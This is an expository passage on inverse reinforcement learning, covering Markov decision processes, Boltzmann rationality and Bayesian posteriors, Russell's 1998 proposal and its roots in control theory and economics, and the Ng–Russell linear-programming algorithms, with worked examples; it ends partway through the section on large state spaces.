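# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: From Russell's 1998 Proposal to Bayesian Posteriors over Rewards

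## Background: rewards, policies and Bayes' rule

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. The agent may be a driver, an animal or another program. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that biologists have used IRL to study animal behaviour, and that engineers use it to obtain objectives that are hard to write down. Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over the agent's possible objectives, whereas earlier versions returned a single answer. Researchers later built on that distribution in theories of machines that are unsure of their own objective and therefore have a reason to defer to people.

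The method relies on two older pieces of mathematics, a model of sequential choices and Bayes' rule for updating beliefs from evidence.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts step by step in a world that responds to its actions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a discount factor γ, and transition probabilities T(s,a,s′), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

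Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate the idea in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, with a robot that collects empty drink cans. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the robot has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Searching with a high battery leaves it high with some fixed probability and otherwise drains it to low. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies and someone has to rescue it.

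"Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the modeller describes the state. If the robot's motor overheated after three searches in a row, the state would have to include the number of recent searches.

The reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of these numbers over time. Some authors instead assign rewards to state-action pairs, or to transitions from one state to the next. For a single environment with known transition probabilities, the choice hardly matters, because averaging a transition's reward over the possible next states leaves every optimal value unchanged. Skalse and Abate warn that this equivalence no longer holds once the transition probabilities change. The formulas here use rewards on states, as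 Ramachandran and Amir do in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2007 paper that introduced the Bayesian method.

This set-up assumes that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward. Sutton and Barto call this the reward hypothesis. IRL takes it for granted and tries to find the reward function. However, Skalse and Abate cite earlier work of their own with examples of natural preferences that no reward function can express.

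A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the robot.

To compare policies one needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual way is discounting. The agent multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on, so that a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … is worth

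R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0 the agent would consider only the immediate reward, and as γ approaches 1 it gives later rewards more weight. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step would add up to infinity, but with it the total is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

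### Values and the Bellman equation

The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. The optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a), is more useful for IRL. It is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Because Q* covers every action, including those a sensible agent would reject, it can be used to measure how much expected reward a mistake loses.

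Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words: the worth of an action is the reward of the present state, plus the discounted average worth of the states it may lead to, assuming the agent makes the best choice available when it gets there. In symbols:

Q*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Writing V*(s) for the largest Q-value in state s shortens this to

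Q*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) V*(s′)

Q* appears on both sides of the definition, so the definition is a system of equations, with one for each pair of state and action. For a finite MDP with γ below 1, this system has exactly one solution. An agent that has the solution can act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Finding the solution can take a lot of computation. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take the fastest computers of the time thousands of years, so practical methods approximate the solution. This matters even more in IRL, where a program may have to recompute Q-values for every reward function it considers.

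### Two rooms

A small example illustrates most of the later ideas. An agent in a start state has two actions, going to room A or going to room B, and it stays forever in the room it enters. The reward is 0 in the start state, *a* at every step in room A, and *b* at every step in room B. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent goes to A, it collects 0 now, then a at each later step. The discounted total is

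0 + 0.9a + 0.81a + 0.729a + … = 9a

The Bellman equation gives the same figure with less work. Once the agent is in room A, its value V*(A) must equal the present reward plus 0.9 times that same value, since tomorrow looks exactly like today. So V*(A) = a + 0.9 V*(A), which gives V*(A) = 10a. The start state is one step earlier and pays nothing, so

Q*(start, go to A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10a = 9a

By the same reasoning, Q*(start, go to B) = 9b. The factor of 9 depends on the discounting convention. Sutton and Barto do not discount the reward that immediately follows an action, so if the agent collected a or b on arrival, their convention would give 10a and 10b.

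An optimal agent goes to A if a is larger than b, goes to B if b is larger, and may go to either if a and b are equal.

### From reward to behaviour and back

Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to a policy, as the example above did. Someone supplies the reward function, and an algorithm finds a policy that earns a lot of reward, often by trial and error in an environment whose transition probabilities are initially unknown. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that this approach is attractive because stating the goal of a task is often easier than spelling out every step.

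Most adults can easily demonstrate driving, but it is very hard to write a formula that scores every situation on the road. IRL, which Stuart Russell proposed under that name in 1998, therefore works in reverse, inferring a reward function from behaviour. The literature usually calls the person or agent who provides the behaviour the "expert", though "demonstrator" is more neutral because they may not be an expert.

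To infer rewards from actions, a method needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's rewards produce those actions. The simplest is that the demonstrator acts optimally. In the two-room world, an optimal agent always goes to A, whether the rewards for A and B are 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.999, although the choice barely matters in the second case. A single trip to B would be impossible in both cases. This is a crude model of people, who make mistakes and make more of them when little is at stake.

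### Boltzmann rationality

The usual repair is to assume that better actions are likelier but that every action has some chance. Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its optimal Q-value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s,a′))

The denominator adds the same exponential over all available actions, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random. As β grows towards infinity, all the probability moves onto the optimal actions.

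Take the two rooms with a = 1, b = 0 and β = 2/9. The Q-values are 9 and 0. Multiplying by β gives 2 and 0, and the exponentials of those are 7.39 and 1. The agent therefore goes to A with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and makes the mistake of going to B about one time in eight. Other settings give other odds:

| Rewards (a, b) | β | Probability of room A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 1/9 | 0.73 |
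| (1, 0) | 2/9 | 0.88 |
| (1, 0) | 4/9 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0.9) | 2/9 | 0.55 |

In the last row, room A is still slightly better, and the agent is close to indifferent. With β fixed at 2/9, the formula for this example simplifies to P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−2(a − b))), so P(A) depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

The notation and name for β vary between papers. Ramachandran and Amir write α for β and describe it as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. Other papers use 1/β and call it the temperature, while Skalse and Abate call β itself the temperature.

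The Boltzmann rule is older than IRL. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which a person picks each option with a probability proportional to its desirability. If desirability is the exponential of reward, the Boltzmann rule follows. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) says that several research groups arrived at the rule separately, with different motives. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes two of the justifications. One is that the rule gives the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) that fits certain facts about the observed behaviour. The other is that it describes an agent for whom working out the best choice takes energy. The paper still argues for richer models of human reasoning.

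The Boltzmann rule has trouble when options resemble one another. If two rooms are equally good and have one door each, the agent goes to room A half the time. If room B gets two more doors, there are four actions with equal Q-values, and the chance of going to A drops to a quarter, though neither room has become better or worse. Bobu and colleagues tested whether people behave like this by showing online participants routes across a grid. With one good route on each side of an obstacle, 47.5% chose the left. A separate group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann rule predicted that the left share would fall to 23%, but it fell to 41%. Their own model, which gives less weight to near-duplicates, predicted 47.5%. The result is clear evidence against the Boltzmann figure but weaker evidence for the alternative, since the second group had only 37 people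 and a gap of six or seven points could easily be noise.

The rule also covers only one kind of error, that of a demonstrator who knows the values of the options but sometimes chooses a worse one. To model a demonstrator who is still learning those values, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has to add the assumption that the learner's estimates converge on the truth. Ramachandran and Amir exclude demonstrators who take random actions to explore.

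Other errors lean consistently in one direction. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) study these in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots in which people compare pairs of answers and a model learns a reward from the comparisons. The standard model of those comparisons is the Boltzmann rule with two options, the same curve as in the two-room example. Developers typically use the same β for all annotators and questions. Horter and colleagues instead lower β for a comparison, giving it less weight, when a language model judges that a cognitive bias probably shaped the annotator's choice.

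Even so, Ghosal and colleagues found that the rule remained useful for people with systematic biases, provided that β was fitted to data on how those people actually choose. When β is uncertain, they advise erring on the low side, because with too high a β the learner interprets mistakes as deliberate choices.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of behaviour for a known reward. Going the other way requires Bayes' rule, which the English clergyman Thomas Bayes worked out in an essay that appeared only after his death. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

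P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, and dividing by it makes the posteriors of all the competing hypotheses sum to 1.

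Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that it is raining, and a colleague walks in with a wet coat. If coats are wet 90% of the time when it rains and 5% of the time otherwise, your probability of rain rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls "likelihood" an unfortunate piece of terminology, and the term does mislead people. In the example, the likelihoods are 0.9 for rain and 0.05 for no rain. They do not sum to 1, and neither is the probability that it is raining. A likelihood measures how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence, and a hypothesis that predicts it very well can still be improbable if its prior was tiny.

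The posterior after one observation becomes the prior for the next. If a second colleague comes in with a wet coat, and the two coats are independent given the weather, the probability of rain rises from 82% to about 99%.

### One answer or a distribution

You can report a posterior in full or reduce it to a point estimate, a single best guess. Suppose a friend's train arrives at either nine or ten o'clock, but you have forgotten which and think both equally probable. The average of the distribution is half past nine, when no train arrives. Picking one of the two hours at random is no better, because it hides that the other was just as probable. The full distribution keeps that information, so you can see that you should call and ask.

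Statisticians can reduce a posterior to a point estimate in several ways. The mean minimizes the expected squared error, the median minimizes the expected absolute error, and the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the hypothesis at the distribution's highest peak. Ramachandran and Amir observe that the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks, so they consider the mean more representative than the MAP estimate. The mean can fail too, as in the train example.

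A distribution over rewards takes more computation than a single estimate. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states, but had already applied point-estimate methods to simulated robots with continuous movements.

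## Russell's 1998 proposal and the earlier work it drew on

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed IRL in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page extended abstract for a conference on computational learning theory. Most of its 23 references concern reinforcement learning or environments that an agent can only partly observe. The other nine, on animals, economics and decision analysis, roughly show where the inverse problem came from.

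Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with first stating the problem, and add that he suggested directions for research but gave no algorithm. The first algorithms appeared in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

### The problem

As Adams and colleagues restate it, the observer has

- the agent's behaviour over time, in varying circumstances,
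- measurements of the information that reaches the agent, and
- a model of the environment,

and has to determine the reward function that the agent is optimizing.

The two-room example shows why the circumstances should vary. If an optimal agent goes to room A, an observer learns that a is at least as large as b, but not how much they differ. If the corridor to A is made n steps longer, with no reward for the extra steps, going to A is worth 9 × 0.9ⁿ × a, while going to B is still worth 9b. If both rewards are positive and the agent chooses A with three extra steps but B with four, then b must lie between about 0.66a and 0.73a.

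The agent's information matters because people and animals act on what they perceive. If someone has swapped the signs on the doors, an agent that wants A will walk into B, and an observer who doesn't know about the signs will wrongly conclude that it wants B. The observer also needs the model of the environment, because if the door to A jams nine times out of ten, an agent may sensibly go to B even though A has the higher reward.

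Later definitions are narrower. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a set of recorded sequences of states and actions and an MDP whose reward function is missing. In the classical version they describe, the agent sees the complete state, so a record of what it observes, the second item on Russell's list, would add nothing to the record of states and is not needed.

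### Why look for a reward?

One motive was scientific. In the 1990s researchers were using reinforcement learning to model animals, and Russell cited such work on foraging bees and on how birds learn to sing. Anyone who builds such a model has to supply a reward function, and unlike in chess, no rules specify what it should be. A bee might seek only nectar, or it might trade nectar against flying time and the risk of meeting a predator. The reward function is therefore a hypothesis about the animal that needs evidence.

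Russell also cited two papers on horses that illustrate this kind of evidence. In 1981 Hoyt and Taylor found that a horse tends to use whichever gait uses the least energy at its current speed, which suggests that horses minimize energy. Ten years later Farley and Taylor found that horses start to gallop at speeds where trotting would still use less energy, and that the switch reduces the peak forces on their muscles and bones. Horses carrying weights switched at a lower speed but at about the same level of force. The weights were a change of circumstances in Russell's sense, and they helped to distinguish minimizing energy from limiting peak force, which are harder to tell apart in horses running without weights.

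People's rewards are also hard to write down. Arora and Doshi report that Russell suggested IRL as a way to build computational models of human and animal behaviour. They also point to later work in cognitive science that infers a person's goal by running a model of planning in reverse.

The other motive was that a reward function may describe a task more compactly than a policy does, and may transfer better to new situations. A complete policy for backgammon needs an entry for every position, while the reward function can depend only on who won. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the point that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward may still apply. For example, a robot arm that has memorized a sequence of movements fails if someone moves the cup, but if it has learned that holding the cup is rewarding, it can plan a new sequence.

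Experiments support this with some qualifications. Adams and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared IRL with methods that copy the policy directly. IRL clearly did better when the experimenters changed the environment's dynamics. When the dynamics stayed the same and the reward was complicated, estimating the reward first tended to add errors. The same researchers later found that IRL could do better in that case too, if it had a good representation of the reward and the transitions.

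Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raise a more basic difficulty. A reward inferred from city driving may explain that driving perfectly and still fail in the countryside, because it reflects how city traffic moves as well as what drivers want. The transfer argument holds for the true reward, but not necessarily for one that merely fits the data.

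Learned rewards are also not always compact. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips. Its reward function has 360 million parameters, but it still improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

### Inverse problems in control theory

Engineers had studied a similar inverse problem decades earlier. Optimal control looks for the best policy under a given cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and inverse optimal control looks for the cost function given the policy. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) traces the subject to a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman. Kalman considered systems in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and the control input, with quadratic costs and a policy that is linear in the state. He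 gave a necessary and sufficient condition for such a policy to be optimal.

A thermostat is a small example. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room misses its target temperature, and u the thermostat's correction, so that the error an hour later is x + u. The cost of each hour is qx² + ru², without discounting, where q ≥ 0 weights discomfort and r > 0 weights effort. An engineer observes that the thermostat halves the error every hour, so u = −x/2, and wants to know which weights would make this optimal.

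Write px² for the total cost from error x onwards under the best policy. The Bellman equation, with costs in place of rewards, is

px² = min_u [qx² + ru² + p(x + u)²]

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to u is zero, so ru + p(x + u) = 0. Substituting u = −x/2 gives p = r. Putting both results into the Bellman equation gives r = q + r/4 + r/4, so q = r/2. The thermostat is optimal if the weight on discomfort is half the weight on effort. The calculation determines only the ratio of the weights, because doubling both would not change which behavior is optimal.

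Some policies are not optimal under any cost of the permitted kind. For example, a thermostat that overcorrects, with u = −1.5x, turns an error of 2 degrees into −1, then 0.5, and so on towards zero. The same calculation gives q = −4.5r, a negative weight on discomfort, which is not permitted.

Kalman solved the problem for systems with a single control input. In 1994 Stephen Boyd and colleagues characterized the general linear-quadratic case with a linear matrix inequality, a type of constraint that computers can handle efficiently. With several state variables and inputs, q, r and p become matrices, but once the policy is known, the equations are still linear in them, as they were for the thermostat. A program can search for matrices that satisfy the equations, or establish that none exist.

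According to Adams and colleagues, control engineers cared mainly about stability, had little interest in anyone's preferences, and developed the first inverse algorithms because the forward equations were so hard to solve. The engineers' methods did not need demonstrations, which Adams and colleagues consider the clearest difference from IRL. The two fields became practically indistinguishable after 2012, when control researchers began to work from observed trajectories.

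*Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* instead distinguishes IRL by its lack of access to the system's dynamics. That fits some recent methods but not Russell's problem, where a model of the environment is given. Russell cites neither Kalman nor Boyd, so the resemblance to control theory is not evidence that he borrowed from it.

### Economists and decision analysts

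Russell did cite economists, including Thomas Sargent, whose 1978 paper on the demand for labour used data on employment and wages to estimate the parameters of the objective he assumed firms maximize. These parameters included the cost of changing the size of the workforce. Sargent also assumed rational expectations, meaning that firms' beliefs about the future match the actual probabilities.

Economists call this structural estimation. It is meant to recover the preferences and beliefs behind people's choices, while "reduced-form" methods only summarize the choices. Rawat and Rust compare this distinction to the one between IRL and imitation learning.

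John Rust applied structural estimation to MDPs in 1987, in a study of a maintenance manager who decided when to replace the engines of city buses. Rust used the buses' mileages and the replacement dates to estimate how heavily the manager weighed the cost of a new engine against the cost of running an old one. His method solves the Bellman equation for a candidate set of costs, computes how probable the recorded decisions would be under those costs, then adjusts the costs to raise that probability and repeats. Many IRL algorithms have the same two loops, an outer loop that searches over rewards and an inner loop that solves the MDP for each candidate.

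A manager doesn't always make the same decision at the same mileage, and a model with one optimal action per state would give the exceptions zero probability. Rust assumed that the reward has an additional part that the manager sees and the economist doesn't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, illustrates this with commuters who consider cost, time, reliability and safety, when the analyst has data only on cost and time. If the hidden part follows a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form as the Boltzmann rule. (The Q-values are slightly different, since they include the hidden rewards that the person expects to receive later.)

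Under Boltzmann rationality, someone who picks the option with the lower Q-value has made a mistake, while in Rust's model the person had a good reason that the observer couldn't see. Both accounts can fit the same data equally well, but the difference matters for a machine designed to help, because it should correct the choice if it was a mistake and respect it if the person had a good reason.

Economists wanted to know people's preferences so that they could predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so its past is little help in predicting what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. It found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.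 Robert Lucas had argued in 1976 that structural models are better suited to such predictions. He reasoned that behaviour changes with the environment, so a forecast should rest on what stays fixed, which closely resembles Russell's argument about transfer.

Russell's 1998 proposal cites both Sargent's paper and one by Rust on whether people behave as Bellman's principle of optimality predicts. Rawat and Rust's claim that the economic and machine-learning literatures had independent origins is therefore too strong for the problem itself, though it may be true of the algorithms.

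The references also include *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa on multi-attribute utility. Their methods start from a person's answers to questions about trade-offs, such as how much extra cost would be acceptable for a quieter airport, and produce a utility function over all the attributes together. In the simplest case this is a weighted sum. Many IRL methods give the reward the same form,

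R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

where each φ measures one feature of the state and each w is an unknown weight.

Setting such weights by hand takes trial and error. In an example from Arora and Doshi, a car joining a busy motorway has to balance matching the speed of the traffic against keeping its distance from the cars in front and behind. Keeney and Raiffa would question an experienced driver to find the weights. IRL infers them from the driver's behavior, so it also works for drivers who cannot explain what they do and for animals such as bees.

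### What was new

Rust had estimated rewards in an MDP eleven years before Russell's abstract, so the abstract added little new mathematics. Kalman's condition applies to linear systems, and the economists fitted a few parameters in models of particular markets. Russell's contribution was to pose the problem for any agent that reinforcement learning can describe, whether insect, person or machine, and to present it to researchers who build learning programs.

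A reinforcement learning algorithm could also use a recovered reward to produce new behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* lists this use, acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert, alongside the scientific one of finding out what a natural system optimizes.

### Whose reward is unknown?

A biologist who doesn't know what a bee is trying to achieve is still clear about their own aim, which is to understand bees, and their conclusions don't change how the bee forages. But a household robot that is supposed to do what its owner wants, and doesn't know what that is, is uncertain about its own objective. This uncertainty affects what the robot should do next, including whether it should ask before acting.

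Russell's 1998 proposal poses the problem a biologist faces when observing an agent whose reward is unknown. A solution is an accurate account of that agent. The uncertainty mentioned in the abstract's title is about environments, and the references that deal with uncertainty are about agents that cannot fully observe the state of the world, not agents that are unsure of their goals.

The distinction holds even for basic apprenticeship learning, in which the learner adopts the reward it has inferred. The learner settles on an estimate and optimizes it as if someone had supplied it from the start, so no uncertainty about the objective remains when it acts. Adopting a reward also differs from serving the one who has it. A robot that adopted the bee's reward would look for nectar, whereas one designed to help the bee might plant flowers. Russell took up a robot's uncertainty about the objective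 only later, in work with colleagues on machines that defer to people.

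## The Ng–Russell algorithms: finding rewards that make observed behaviour optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* at a machine-learning conference at Stanford in the summer of 2000. The paper begins with the easiest version of the problem, in which the world has finitely many states and only the rewards are unknown. The observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and what the demonstrator would do in every state, and assumes that all of this behaviour is optimal.

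### The optimality condition

Suppose there are N states. Let R be the column vector of their rewards and V the column vector of their values under the demonstrator's policy. For each action a, let P_a be the N-by-N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j after taking action a, so each row adds up to 1.

Ng and Russell label the actions so that the demonstrator's choice is called a1 in every state. This loses no generality, since a1 can mean "turn left" in one state and "brake" in another.

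For a fixed policy and all the states at once, the Bellman equation is

V = R + γP_a1 V

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As long as γ is below 1, the matrix in brackets has an inverse, so

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R

The inverse equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, an expansion that Komanduru and Honorio (2019) use in their proofs in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The powers of P_a1 hold the probabilities of being in each state after one step, two steps and so on. The entry in row i and column j of the inverse is therefore the expected number of visits to state j for a demonstrator who starts in state i, with later visits discounted. Multiplying the inverse by R gives the expected total discounted reward from each starting state.

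A policy is optimal if the demonstrator could never gain by taking some other action once and then going back to the policy. Checking these single deviations is enough, because if none of them helps, V satisfies the Bellman equation, which has only one solution. In state i, taking action a once is worth

R(i) + γP_a(i)V

where P_a(i) is row i of P_a. The reward R(i) is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, and γ multiplies the second term in every case, so neither affects the comparison. What remains is that P_a1 V must be at least as large as P_a V in every row. Substituting the formula for V gives the theorem. The policy is optimal exactly when

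(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every action a other than a1. If the inequality is strict in every row, the policy is the only optimal one.

In the two-room world, let a1 be "go to A" and a2 be "go to B". Once the agent is in a room, both actions leave it there. With γ = 0.9 and the columns in the order start, A, B, the rows are:

| From | Row of P_a1 | Row of P_a2 | Row of (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
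| Start | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 9, 0 |
| Room A | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 0 |
| Room B | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 10 |

The two actions differ only in the start state, where the condition becomes 10a − 10b ≥ 0, or a ≥ b, as expected.

Every inequality in the theorem is linear in R. Planning is nonlinear because the Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions, but here the demonstrator has already chosen the actions, so the maximum disappears. A program can therefore search through all the rewards that fit without solving the MDP again for each candidate, as Rust's method for the bus engines had to do. Having the choices already fixed also made Kalman's inverse problem tractable.

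### Too many rewards

Setting R to zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, whatever the demonstrator does, and so does any constant reward. If every state has reward c, every state is worth c/(1 − γ), so no action leads to a better state than any other. Adding a constant to a reward that satisfies the inequalities, or multiplying it by a positive number, gives another reward that satisfies them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this degeneracy, and constant rewards are the simplest case.

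Some policies are optimal only under constant rewards. For example, a person might always stay in whichever of two connected rooms they are in. Staying in either room is optimal only if its reward is at least as high as the other's, so the two rewards must be equal. The person may just dislike moving, but a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent that.

Komanduru and Honorio sort IRL problems by geometry. Each inequality confines R to one side of a plane through the origin, and the rewards that fit are those on the right side of every plane. In their first case, no reward except zero fits. Constant rewards always fit, however, so this case makes sense only if it means that no other rewards do. In the second case, other rewards also fit, but under each of them the demonstrator's policy ties with another policy. In the third, infinitely many rewards make the demonstrator's policy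 strictly the best. The second case is fragile because, if the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, a small error can break the tie in either direction, and no finite amount of data is certain to settle whether the tie is real.

### Two heuristics and a linear program

To choose one reward from the many that fit, Ng and Russell added two preferences. The first favours rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, summed over all states. The second favours small rewards, and subtracts λ times the sum of their absolute values, where λ ≥ 0 is a number that the user sets. Because margins can grow without limit as the rewards grow, the rewards also need a bound, R_max. The whole problem is then to maximize

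Σ_i min_a≠a1 [(P_a1(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R] − λ Σ_i |R(i)|

subject to

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a other than a1, and |R(i)| ≤ R_max for every state i.

The minimum over actions picks out the closest competitor in each state. Minimums and absolute values aren't linear, but both can be rewritten in linear form. Each state gets an extra variable that may not exceed any of the margins there, and maximizing raises it until it equals the smallest margin. A similar variable replaces each absolute value. The result is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables, without getting stuck at an answer that is only locally optimal.

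Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, value the method for that last property. Most later IRL methods search for a local optimum, so two laboratories can get different rewards from the same data. That is a serious problem for neuroscientists who plan further experiments around the reward they infer for an animal. Reproducible answers can still be wrong, and whether this method's answers are right depends heavily on its heuristics.

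The penalty on absolute values tends to set many rewards to exactly zero, which is why Ng and Russell regard the results as simple. It can also be read as a Bayesian prior belief that most rewards are close to zero. As λ rises, more rewards drop to zero, and above some critical value all of them do. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for a value of λ at which all rewards are certain to be zero, and recommend searching for a λ just below the critical value to get the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

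### Solving the two-room example

Suppose the observer sees the agent go to A and allows rewards between −1 and 1. Only the start state contributes a margin, so the program maximizes

10(a − b) − λ(|a| + |b| + |r|)

where r is the reward of the start state and a must be at least b. (Measured in Q-values the margin would be 9(a − b). The matrix form leaves out a factor of γ, which only changes the scale of λ.)

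Raising a above zero adds 10 to the objective for each unit of reward and subtracts λ. Lowering b below zero does the same. If λ is below 10, the objective is therefore largest at a = 1 and b = −1. If λ is above 10, it is largest when both are zero. If λ is exactly 10, all values of a from 0 to 1 and b from −1 to 0 are equally good. The start state's reward does not affect the margin, so it is zero for any positive λ.

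The answer is therefore (1, −1) for λ below 10 and (0, 0) above it. Tuning λ doesn't help, because a value just below 10 gives the same extreme answer as no penalty.

The agent's choice showed only that A is at least as good as B. The first heuristic, which treats every choice as if it made a large difference, gave B the lowest possible reward, and the bound set the numbers. With R_max = 100, the same choice would give (100, −100). If the observer had allowed only rewards from 0 to 1, which Zhu and colleagues suggest when there is reason to think rewards are not negative, it would give (1, 0), making B neutral instead of terrible.

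This matters when a robot uses the learned reward in a new environment. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for room A and 0.9 for room B, room A is now locked, and the robot can either enter B or wait in the start state, where the reward is 0. Entering B has a true value of 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. A robot that has learned (1, −1) would reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly in the original environment, but here it assigns entering B a value of −9 and waits outside forever.

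Other tie-breakers give different rewards. Komanduru and Honorio point out that the heuristics were chosen simply to single out one solution. They require every margin to be at least 1 and then look for the smallest rewards that satisfy this. For the choice in the start state, this gives a − b = 0.1, a twentieth of the difference that Ng and Russell's program finds. It also leaves a tie, because (0.1, 0), (0, −0.1) and all the points between them are equally small.

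Their version did better in a test where the program had to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. The researchers generated thirty random MDPs with five states and five actions, and another thirty with seven of each, and checked whether the inferred reward made the demonstrator's policy optimal under the true probabilities. With enough samples their method succeeded almost every time, while the Ng–Russell program often failed, probably because it maximizes the sum of the margins. That sum can be large even if the margin in one state is zero, and a small error in the probabilities is then enough to make the demonstrator's action in that state look like a mistake. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, since the test included only MDPs where a strict margin was possible in every state, as that method requires. The discount factor was also only 0.1, so the agents hardly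 looked ahead.

A better way to break ties is to get more evidence. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) still has to rule out the all-zero reward, but does so with a few recordings of behaviour known to be worse than the demonstrator's. The method picks the reward that best separates the demonstrations from these recordings, so the margin has to be wide only against behaviour identified as worse, rather than against every alternative in every state.

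### Large state spaces

The first algorithm needs a separate reward for every state, which is impossible if the state is, say, a car's position and velocity. Ng and Russell's second algorithm uses the weighted sum of features familiar from decision analysis, and looks for the weights w₁, …, w_k, each between −1 and 1. The values of a policy are linear in the rewards, so they split up in the same way. If V₁ is the value function the demonstrator's policy would have if the first feature were the whole reward, and so on, then

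V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + … + w_kV_k(s)

The program estimates each V_i once and can then compute the policy's value for any weights as a weighted sum of these estimates. Optimality still requires that in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high after a1 as after any other action.

There are now infinitely many such conditions, so the algorithm checks only a finite sample of states. A second difficulty is that the features may be too crude. Perhaps no weighted sum of them, apart from zero, makes the demonstrator's policy optimal in every sampled state. Ng and Russell therefore allow violations but charge for them. If x is the demonstrator's margin over another action, the algorithm counts it as

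p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and 2x if x < 0

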